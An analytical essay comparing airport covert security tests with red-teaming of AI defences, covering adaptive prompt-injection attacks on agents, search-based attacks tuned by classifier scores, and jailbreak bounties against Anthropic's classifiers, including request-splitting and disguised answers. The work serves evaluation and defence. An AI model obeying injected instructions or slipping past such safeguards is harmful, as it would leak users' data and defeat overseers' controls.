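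AI developers have the same difficulty with the rarest and most dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. To find out whether a filter would stop someone seeking help with a biological weapon, testers still mostly have to write the requests themselves, and a model may recognise them as a test.

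## The 2015 tests that screeners failed 67 times in 70

Screeners are more likely to pass a covert test if they know about it, but those tested by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security in 2015 did badly even if they were warned. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), published by ABC News on 1 June, reported that screeners had missed the fake bomb or banned weapon in 67 of 70 tests. Its sources were officials briefed on the results. In one test, the tester set off a metal detector, and a screener patted him down without finding the fake bomb taped to his back.

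The government would not confirm the figure. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said the results were classified, according to GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015). The public version of the report, DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), is a one-page summary that omits the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results.

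The figure is probably right all the same. Thune and Nelson, the two senior members of the Senate's commerce and transportation committee, repeated it publicly in *Joint Thune and Nelson Statement on TSA Checkpoint Test Failure*, and Inspector General John Roth did not dispute it when members of Congress quoted it to him. Some of ABC's other details were less reliable. The story described tests at dozens of airports, but Roth (2015) testified in *TSA* that there were eight.

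According to the summary, the auditors were checking body scanners, their software and the screeners. A body scanner checks for objects under clothing, including objects without metal. The software marks anything unusual with a box on a generic outline of a body, and a screener then has to find out what is there. The checkpoint therefore stops a hidden object only if the scanner flags it and the screener's search finds it. If the scanner flags a share *a* of the objects, and searches find a share *r* of those, the detection rate is *a* × *r*. With invented figures of 80% for *a* and 5% for *r*, the checkpoint would stop 4% of the objects, about the share that screeners stopped in 2015. In an AI filter, by contrast, any one layer can usually block a request by itself.

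### What the figure measures

Screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, a miss rate of 95.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 99%. If the true rate were below 88%, a result this bad would occur less than one time in 40, so bad luck can't explain much of it.

The interval is valid only if the tests were independent, and they probably weren't. Seventy tests at eight airports is about nine per airport, so several may have involved the same shift or scanner. Roth said the results were consistent across every airport. With only three detections in total, screeners at five or more of the airports must have caught nothing. But nine tests are too few to show much about a single airport, because screeners who normally catch a quarter of the objects would miss nine in a row about one time in 13.

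A bigger limitation is that the interval allows only for sampling luck, and the auditors weren't trying to draw a representative sample of all US screening. Roth called the work "penetration testing", which means looking for ways through a defence. The airports were a mix of sizes and included some with private screeners, and the objects had to challenge the body scanners. The result applies only to those objects, hidden in those ways, at those airports. It doesn't show that screeners miss 96% of the guns that passengers leave in their carry-on bags, which go through an X-ray machine. Screeners found about four guns a day in 2013, according to a hearing transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives.

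Roth told Congress that the tests covered the checkpoint as a whole, and that it would be misleading to imply they did not reflect "the effectiveness of the totality of aviation security". Peter Neffenger, who had taken over the TSA that summer, said they covered only a "discrete segment" of its defences. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Reform and Improvement* (2015) records the exchange. Roth was right that a tester had to get past every part of the checkpoint, but "totality" was too strong because the tests didn't cover intelligence work, air marshals or locked cockpit doors.

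The test was narrow, but the result was still very bad news because it covered the TSA's main defence against its main worry. The agency had bought body scanners to find bombs without metal parts, which its previous head had called the greatest threat to aircraft.

### Auditors or "super terrorists"

That previous head, John Pistole, had also given the best-known reason for not taking covert tests at face value. In February 2013 a tester from the TSA's own red team got a fake bomb not much larger than a deck of cards through Newark airport, though the screener who patted the tester down came close to finding it. Pistole told a House subcommittee that the red team were "super terrorists" because they knew exactly what the machines could detect and what rules the screeners followed, and that they could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage.

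ABC repeated the remark in its 2015 story and also called the Inspector General's testers a red team. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Homeland Security officials also implied these testers had training in getting past security. Roth contradicted them, telling Senator Ben Sasse that the testers were auditors from his own staff with no specialised background or training in such work.

Pistole had been talking about different people, so both men could have been right, but the same score would mean different things in the two cases. If experts who know every rule get through 96% of the time, that is close to a worst case. A less expert attacker would probably fail more often, though the test can't show how much more. If untrained auditors get through 96% of the time, a terrorist group with time to study and rehearse should do at least as well.

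Roth's description is the better guide to the 2015 tests, but it doesn't settle how realistic they were. Much of the skill in a covert test can go into building the object and choosing where to hide it, so an auditor with no training could carry a device that an expert had designed to exploit a scanner's weak point. The public accounts don't say who designed the objects, but Roth's office had been running covert tests since 2004 and had access to the TSA's records. An auditor also has less reason than a bomber to look nervous.

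Roth also answered the charge that his tests were unrealistically hard by saying that the TSA's own covert tests had given very similar results. If the TSA's testers were as expert as Pistole said, and the auditors as ordinary as Roth said, expertise seems to have made little difference. An ordinary attacker might then have done nearly as well as a "super terrorist". But both sets of results are secret, and the TSA's testers may have set themselves a harder task.

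Stating the attacker's knowledge and resources before a test, as Clymer and colleagues do in their AI example, would prevent much of this argument.

### The audits before 2015

The result didn't surprise Roth, whose office had published more than 115 audits and inspections of the TSA over eleven years. Eight of the audits had used covert tests of passenger and baggage screening. In *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration*, Roth (2015) said the TSA had spent billions on security technology, yet tests of certain systems had shown "no resulting improvement". Human error was a repeated cause of failure, often because somebody had not followed the procedure.

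The clearest case was checked luggage. The Inspector General's office reported on its screening in 2009 and again in September 2014. In between, the TSA spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training, but the second report found no improvement. The TSA also had no process for finding out why a machine had missed a test object, and it could not independently check whether the machines in airports met the required standard. The two reports are better evidence about progress than the 67 misses because the same office examined the same part of the system twice, although outsiders can't tell whether the second set of tests was harder.

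Roth also thought that the TSA had known about its weaknesses and kept quiet. He told the House subcommittee in October 2015 that the agency had disputed the methods of an earlier round of his tests, in about 2012, although its own testing had found almost the same thing. Nobody at the TSA had told the department's leaders about the problem, and the 2015 results surprised them. In its budget request for fiscal year 2016, the TSA proposed cutting 1,666 screeners, on the grounds that it could now concentrate on riskier passengers.

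Roth thought the agency either didn't understand the risk or understood it and didn't respond suitably. The covert tests make the second explanation more likely, at least for the officials who had seen the results.

### Retraining and the queues of 2016

Within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results, Johnson called in the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan. Retraining began on 29 May, three days before ABC reported the tests. On the day of the report, he moved Melvin Carraway, the TSA's acting head, to another job in the department and told the agency to revise its procedures and retest its equipment, according to Associated Press' *Homeland to revise airport screening; TSA head reassigned* (2015). He said such numbers "never look good out of context", as quoted in UPI's *TSA Chief Reassigned After Airport Screeners Fail 95 Percent of Security Tests*.

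By the end of September the TSA had retrained nearly all its screeners. They learned about the current threat and the limits of their machines, practised searching people for bomb parts, and discussed how to deal with passengers who try to talk their way out of a search. The course also covered the failures the auditors had found. The TSA brought back hand-held metal detectors to help screeners resolve alarms, and had more passengers swabbed at random for explosives.

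Teaching screeners about known failures was sensible but, like retraining an AI filter on known jailbreaks, it should help most against similar attacks.

A team of officials and front-line staff concluded that retraining would not be enough, because screeners regularly showed in their annual evaluations that they knew how to do the job. Neffenger put much of the blame on the TSA's emphasis on short queues, which had pressured screeners to clear passengers without properly resolving alarms. Roering (2015), a TSA whistleblower, had described the same priorities to a Senate committee in June. Managers tracked waiting times every day, but the results of local covert tests did not count towards any performance measure. Neffenger promised managers a new scorecard that gave more weight to security.

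The TSA also changed who could use its faster lanes. Under a practice called managed inclusion, it had been sending some passengers through PreCheck lanes without vetting them, to use spare capacity. Roth's office had advised against this, but the TSA had rejected the advice. In September 2015 it stopped using one form of the practice, but it kept some rules that gave lighter screening to broad groups of people it had not assessed individually.

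Long queues followed in 2016. Zenko attributed the queues early that year to the reforms and retraining. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, put most of the blame on staffing. The TSA had asked to cut 1,441 screeners in fiscal year 2015, expecting PreCheck to let it manage with fewer people. It now had fewer screeners and more passengers than ever. Roth thought the planned cuts would have been far too optimistic even without the tighter screening.

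Roth's explanation probably accounts for more of the delay than the retraining does, since the main course had ended months earlier. But the other reforms must have added to the delay, because passengers take longer to screen when they no longer qualify for a PreCheck lane or when a screener investigates their alarms properly. Stricter screening made the public wait longer, whether or not it caught more weapons.

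In June 2016 the TSA still had 21 of its 22 major corrective actions open. Roth was nevertheless satisfied with the response, telling senators that the agency was examining its deficiencies honestly "for the first time in memory". That was a judgement about its attitude, and only more tests could show whether detection had improved.

### The 2017 retest

The DHS Office of Inspector General reported on new checkpoint tests in September 2017. Its public summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness*, is one paragraph long and gives no miss rate. An ABC source put the rate at around 80%, according to International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, attended a classified briefing on the results and called it "disturbing". The TSA accepted the findings.

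| | 2015 report | 2017 report |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors tested | Body scanners, their software and screeners | Checkpoint equipment and screeners |
| Recommendations | One | Eight |
| Official miss rate | Secret | Secret |
| Miss rate in the press | 67 of 70, or about 96% | About 80%, with no number of tests |

The fall in the failure rate from 95% to 80% looks like progress, but how large it looks depends on whether one counts misses or detections. Misses fell by about a sixth, while detections rose more than fourfold, from 4% to 20%. If the auditors again ran 70 tests, an 80% failure rate would mean 56 misses, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

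But the two rounds may not have measured the same thing. The 2015 summary focuses on body scanners, while the 2017 summary refers to checkpoint equipment in general. If the later tests included more objects that were easy to find, the miss rate would have fallen even if screeners had not improved. The FAA's combined score rose in 1999 for this reason. If the later tests were harder, screeners may have improved more than the figures suggest.

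After the 2015 tests, the TSA taught its screeners about the failures, so a better score on an exact repeat might have shown only that they remembered the lesson. New objects would have avoided this, but they might have been easier or harder to find than the old ones. The auditors could have avoided both problems by preparing two equally hard sets of objects in 2015, using one and keeping the other secret until the retest.

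Screeners may also have caught more objects because they searched more people. The TSA had told them to resolve every alarm and had added random checks, so part of any gain could have come with more false alarms. Neither summary gives a false-alarm rate. Real attacks on US checkpoints are too rare to show whether the defence improved.

Later results were no more useful to outsiders. HSToday describes another covert test by the Inspector General, this time of checked luggage. The public summary again reported vulnerabilities but did not disclose the recommendations or give a detection rate. Roth thought the TSA was justified in keeping its results secret because the details could help an attacker. But the government could have said whether detection had improved without giving the rates, as GAO had done for the FAA's tests in 2000.

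## Twelve AI defences retested by attackers who adapted

Outsiders know the result of the 2015 checkpoint tests only from a leak, but a comparable test of AI defences was published in 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team used adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised against the particular defence being tested. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

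Only two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page. The attacker wants the agent to do something its user never asked for, such as sending out private files. Developers use much the same techniques against both, including extra training and classifiers, and can make the same mistakes when testing them.

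### The defences and the attackers

Three of the defences added wording to the model's instructions, for example by marking outside text as untrusted or repeating the user's request after it. Three retrained the model. Four were classifiers that looked for injected instructions, including Model Armor, a proprietary Google service. The last two relied on a check that their designers assumed the attacker would not know about. One of these, MELON, ran the agent a second time without the user's request and raised an alarm if the agent took the same action again. Members of the team had helped write two of the 12 defences.

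The main attacker against four defences, including both jailbreak defences, was a language model that learned by trial and error. It had 32 sessions of five tries each for every target. Against the other eight, a search program used a language model to revise attacks up to 800 times per scenario, based on feedback from the defended system. When the defence was a classifier, the feedback included its confidence score. More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the AI agent they were attacking work, but nobody told them whether it had a defence.

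The search program and the contest both used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles e-mail, files, travel bookings and the like. The search program attacked 80 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary task with an action the attacker wanted. Software checked whether the agent had taken that action, which is more reliable than asking a model to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

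### What the attackers achieved

In the table, the fixed attack is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo. The search columns give the share of scenarios in which the program succeeded at least once. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
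|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

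The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defence. A developer who tested only with that attack on that model could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing.

The retrained models did no better. The developers of Meta-SecAlign had reported a success rate of 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search program raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, one of the two jailbreak defences, failed on every harmful request in a public set.

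PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. Nasr and colleagues also wrote that the defences based on added wording protected the model no better than having no defence. That is about right for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attacks' success rate from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 scenarios. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, so some of that drop may be luck.

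People did better than the program on the 29 scenarios that both attacked. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could start independently and the program had one run. Only three contestants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. At the 0.4% rate for one version of Gemini, 500 independent submissions would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. A few success rates are listed as 0.0%, which fits poorly with the paper's statement that contestants beat every challenge, though rounding could explain this.

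### Why the original scores were so good

Most developers had tested their defences by replaying a fixed list of attacks, many of them written with other systems in mind. Let *s*(*a*) be 1 if attack *a* gets through and 0 if it doesn't. A test with *n* fixed attacks measures the average,

(*s*(*a*₁) + … + *s*(*a*ₙ)) / *n*,

whereas an adaptive attacker needs only one attack for which *s*(*a*) = 1. Suppose a defence blocks 99% of all the ways to word a malicious instruction, including every one on the list. Its score on the list is perfect, but an attacker who tries wordings at random will get through after about 100 tries on average, and one who learns from each failure will probably need fewer.

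Some developers had also trained their defences on examples much like those in the test, which has the same effect as training a guard model on public prompts. Data Sentinel, the other defence with a hidden check, was trained against adaptive attacks, and its developers reported that it missed almost none of them. The new attacker still got past it in every case, so a developer's own adaptive test can also be too weak.

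The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two across several defences. On one small model, the average of each defence's worst result rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 points. These attacks may have been weaker than the 2025 team's.

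### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers had already seen defences fail against adaptive attackers in work on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences against such changes, all accepted at a leading conference, and got around seven. Those seven made the harmful changes hard for standard attacks to find but did not eliminate them. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, whose developers had tried adaptive attacks but not thoroughly enough. The 2020 team concluded that nobody could automate such attacks, because each defence needed its own. By 2025 automated attackers could break most defences, though researchers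 still adjusted some of these attackers to the defence, and people still found more holes.

The earlier retests changed practice somewhat. Brian Bell's doctoral dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), credits the 2020 guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gained attention. But the same year, a top security conference accepted another image defence, which Carlini broke by changing one line of code in *yet another broken defense* (2024). After the developers added a new component, he broke that with one line too.

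Developers of prompt-injection defences have also begun to copy the 2025 methods. *SpanGuard* (2026) reports attack success rates of 12.9% and 0.0% under two kinds of search modelled on them. The rates for a competing defence were 9.7% and 19.4%, so the ranking depends on which search the tester uses. These tests are better than replaying old attacks, but developers are still testing their own work, as the developers of the 13 image defences did.

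### Too many tries, or too much knowledge?

One objection is that few real attackers have 800 tries or can see a classifier's confidence score. The number of tries does matter. In the 21 scenarios of Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries*, an AI attacker learns from each response, and its first attempt succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time.

But the search program rarely needed its whole budget. Where it succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Knowledge of the defence helped less than one might expect. On a Llama model protected by MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about the defence and 95% with full details. The contestants also had no details of the defences.

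Access to the target may matter more. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. When their attacker could query GPT-5 directly, at least one of four attempts succeeded on about 30% of tasks. An attacker who can't practise on the target is therefore much less dangerous. But anyone can pay to use a public model, so a criminal can rehearse on a private account before attacking a victim. Rehearsing against a company's private agent is harder because the attacker may not know its instructions and tools.

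### Were the defences only prototypes?

Several of the 12 defences were research projects, not presented as finished products. But Model Armor was a commercial service, and it failed in 90% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study is weaker evidence about the best-protected systems, since companies usually combine several defences. The team wrote that its attacks also beat combinations of classifiers, but it did not test the classifiers that Anthropic built for its own models and offered people money to break.

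The study also left out a type of defence that would probably have done better, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, so hidden instructions can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios, and noted that such systems can handle only a limited range of tasks. Five of the team had helped to write one of them, CaMeL. The technical reason is sound, but the omission means the study doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes adaptive tests for CaMeL and similar systems, and argues that it is still unknown whether these systems would withstand a strong attacker.

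A simpler control outside the model has worked in one test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a persistent AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This approach is less promising for jailbreaks, because a program can easily look for a known password but dangerous advice can take any form.

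### Is a weak defence still worth having?

A defence that attackers can beat may still be useful if it makes them work harder. On Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of tries from 13 to 46 and stopped the search completely in 29% of scenarios. The team accepted that classifiers can block unskilled attackers. It also predicted that a larger budget would produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this.

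The delay has to justify the ordinary tasks that fail because of the defence. A program can easily make an extra 33 tries, and few companies would accept an agent that fails most of its work. Spotlighting looks like a better choice on GPT-5 Mini, where it lowered the attacks' success rate without making the agent less useful.

In a later version of *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) cite the retest and concede that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". They also report that their defence cut the success rate of one adaptive attack, which has full access to the model's internals, from 98.1% to 47.1%. But that protection depended on the attack. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers had AI agents invent new attack algorithms that used the same kind of access. The best one succeeded on all 50 test items against the same model, compared with 82% for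 the best earlier algorithm.

*MINE* (2026) introduces a competing defence and also tests MELON and Prompt Sandwiching. When the attack came in longer documents, its success rate against Prompt Sandwiching rose from 16% to 40%. MELON kept the rate low only by discarding text the model needed, and the model then answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly. The researchers had designed the attack to beat their own defence, so one designed against MELON or Prompt Sandwiching might succeed more often.

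### Newer models and stronger attackers

Models themselves have become much harder to attack since 2025, but stronger attackers have so far kept finding ways in. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Google's models on 100 new scenarios with the company's additional protections switched off. The attacker was a group of AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in only one scenario, while the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66.

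Argon's score depended heavily on which model attacked it. Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries when the attacker was any of three weaker Gemini models, but in only 87 when the attacker was Argon itself. If Google had tested only with the weaker attackers, it could have reported a perfect score, much as the developers of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

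The programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) doubted in *New prompt injection papers* that reliable defences would arrive soon. He preferred a rule proposed at Meta, under which an agent working without supervision could have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The rule doesn't require the model to recognise an attack, but it rules out some of the most useful tasks, such as answering a stranger's e-mail using private files.

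### Compared with the airport tests

The closest airport parallel is from 2015, when a contractor repeated the TSA's local covert tests and found that screeners did worse than the local teams had reported. The Inspector General's tests, in which screeners missed 67 times out of 70, are a looser match because, according to Roth, the TSA's own covert testers had already found similar results.

After the airport result, people argued over whether the testers were ordinary auditors or "super terrorists". The AI retest left less room for that kind of argument, because Nasr and colleagues stated what information each automated attacker had and how many tries it got, and they reported results for human attackers separately. They also attacked named defences on public tasks and described their methods, so Meta-SecAlign's developers could respond in detail and other researchers could attack the same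 model again. Repeating the tests exactly is harder because, as Kurakin and colleagues complain, most researchers keep their attack code private to prevent misuse. Outsiders can't repeat the 2015 airport tests at all, since the government has never published the test objects, hiding places or airport names.

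## Anthropic's classifiers under paid attack, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's classifiers were not among those 12 defences. The company has tested them largely through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they find. It ran several rounds between 2024 and 2026, and both the classifiers and the rules for winning changed over that time.

### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, for example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers in each category. Software translates and rewords them, and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks. The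 classifiers train on these synthetic examples and a pool of harmless material. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add to the list and generate more examples.

One classifier checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. To train the classifier to make this prediction, the designers gave every partial answer the same label as the whole answer. Late in training, they scored it on its highest estimate so far, because one high estimate is enough to stop an answer in real use.

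### The first bounty

Anthropic ran the first bounty for two months. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants tried to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it covered. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they usually wrote "over 3,000".

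An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and passed answers that had at least half as much detail. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the grader required full detail, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this rule because they were mainly worried about people without expertise, who would need reliable help with most steps of a long process and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰,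 or about 0.6%.

That calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes the attacker needs the model for every one. A trained chemist might need help with only one or two, and in that case Willison's objection is right. The questions also varied a lot in difficulty. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question, and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

The grader also had weaknesses. Many of the best reports succeeded by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent, or by producing very long answers that gained points through their length. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers would be much less useful to a criminal than their scores implied. If so, the half-detail results make the classifiers look weaker than they were.

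One report did seem to answer all ten questions, but it had benefited from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a universal jailbreak, because the classifier had worked correctly. That is reasonable for judging the classifier, but a criminal would still have received the text. The TSA's rule for covert tests is stricter, because screeners must both recognise a test object and keep it out.

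The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell a product that refused so much, and a filter that strict ought to be hard to beat. The bounty therefore showed that classifiers could resist a lot of skilled effort, but not yet that they could do so without refusing too many ordinary requests.

### A lighter version and a public challenge

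Sharma and colleagues then built cheaper classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of permitted topics. In a test of about 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The refusal figure amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable in conversations about chemistry. An average over all users will hide most of that, because few people ask a chatbot about chemistry on a given day. The 4.4% figure is limited for a different reason, because Anthropic wrote the attacks itself and used its jailbreak dataset to choose the classifiers' cut-offs. Some of the attack types were absent from the training data, which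 makes this a better test than replaying familiar prompts, but nobody was adapting their attacks to the defence.

People got their chance to adapt in February 2025, when Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat messages and about 3,700 hours of effort. (A chart on the same page gives 339 as the number who passed the first of eight levels, so people who never got that far may be missing from the count.)

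Anthropic offered no prize at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who accused the company of having the community do its work "with no reward". On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The first participant passed the last level on the sixth day, and four had passed it by the end of the seventh. The money may have drawn better attackers, but participants had also had more time to practise.

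All four attackers got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic counted one of their jailbreaks as universal. It called another borderline, because the attacker had fed the model parts of one answer and reworked the jailbreak for several questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. So the number of people who broke the system was one, two or four, depending on how much reworking the rules allowed. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

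The automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on the fourth question. Rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all results, and Anthropic regraded the two participants who had stopped one level short. The grader made the attackers' task easier, because a real poisoner could only check a recipe by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could have patched them.

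### The system of January 2026

Later testing exposed two weaknesses in classifiers that judged requests and answers separately. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only beside the question. These attacks also made the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Since one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, attackers could probably find disguises that did less damage.

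Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the request. This was harder to get past but took 50% more compute to run, so the next version used a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to check what the small one flagged. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the guarded model's internal activity. The probe needs almost no extra compute, because the model has already done most of the computation. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system blocks an exchange if a weighted average of the two scores is too high.

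As with the body scanners tested in 2015, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. Anthropic can set its first stage to flag very readily, though, because a false alarm there uses a little computing time and the user never notices.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four systems under paid attack. It counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got a system to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of a model without safeguards. Running costs in the table are relative to the oldest system.

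| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The classifiers' cost has clearly fallen. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a large model.

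The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for two stages without a probe, the chance of one or none would be nearly 50%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against the old system's 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in their favour less than 5% of the time. This is fair evidence that reading the request and answer together helps, but there is almost no evidence that the last version is more robust than the one before it.

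These calculations treat attempts as independent and the contests as equally hard, and neither is quite true. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top prize from $25,000 to $35,000. It also paid less for attacks that covered fewer questions. Participants may therefore have stopped reporting partial successes, which would lower the count without any change in the classifiers.

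Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 attempts.

Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was an uncertain estimate of how much the lighter classifiers of 2025, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals. Compared with the older system in the table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. All of these rates are far below the prototype's 44%, and they count every block, including justified ones. Before the attacks began, Anthropic set the first two systems to refuse the same share of a public collection of chats, so a stricter cut-off can't explain the difference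 between them.

### Fable 5 and its false alarms

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. When these classifiers flag a request in the chat app, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the app notifies the user. After a false alarm, the user therefore gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, much as a traveller whose bag sets off an alarm is usually searched and still catches the plane.

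Anthropic reported on two contests, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to make a model carry out cyberattack tasks. The public contest targeted Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. It drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours, and produced no universal jailbreak, though two jailbreaks worked on single, simpler tasks. The private contest targeted Fable 5 itself and had received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants found it so difficult that Anthropic continued it as hourly paid work to keep them engaged.

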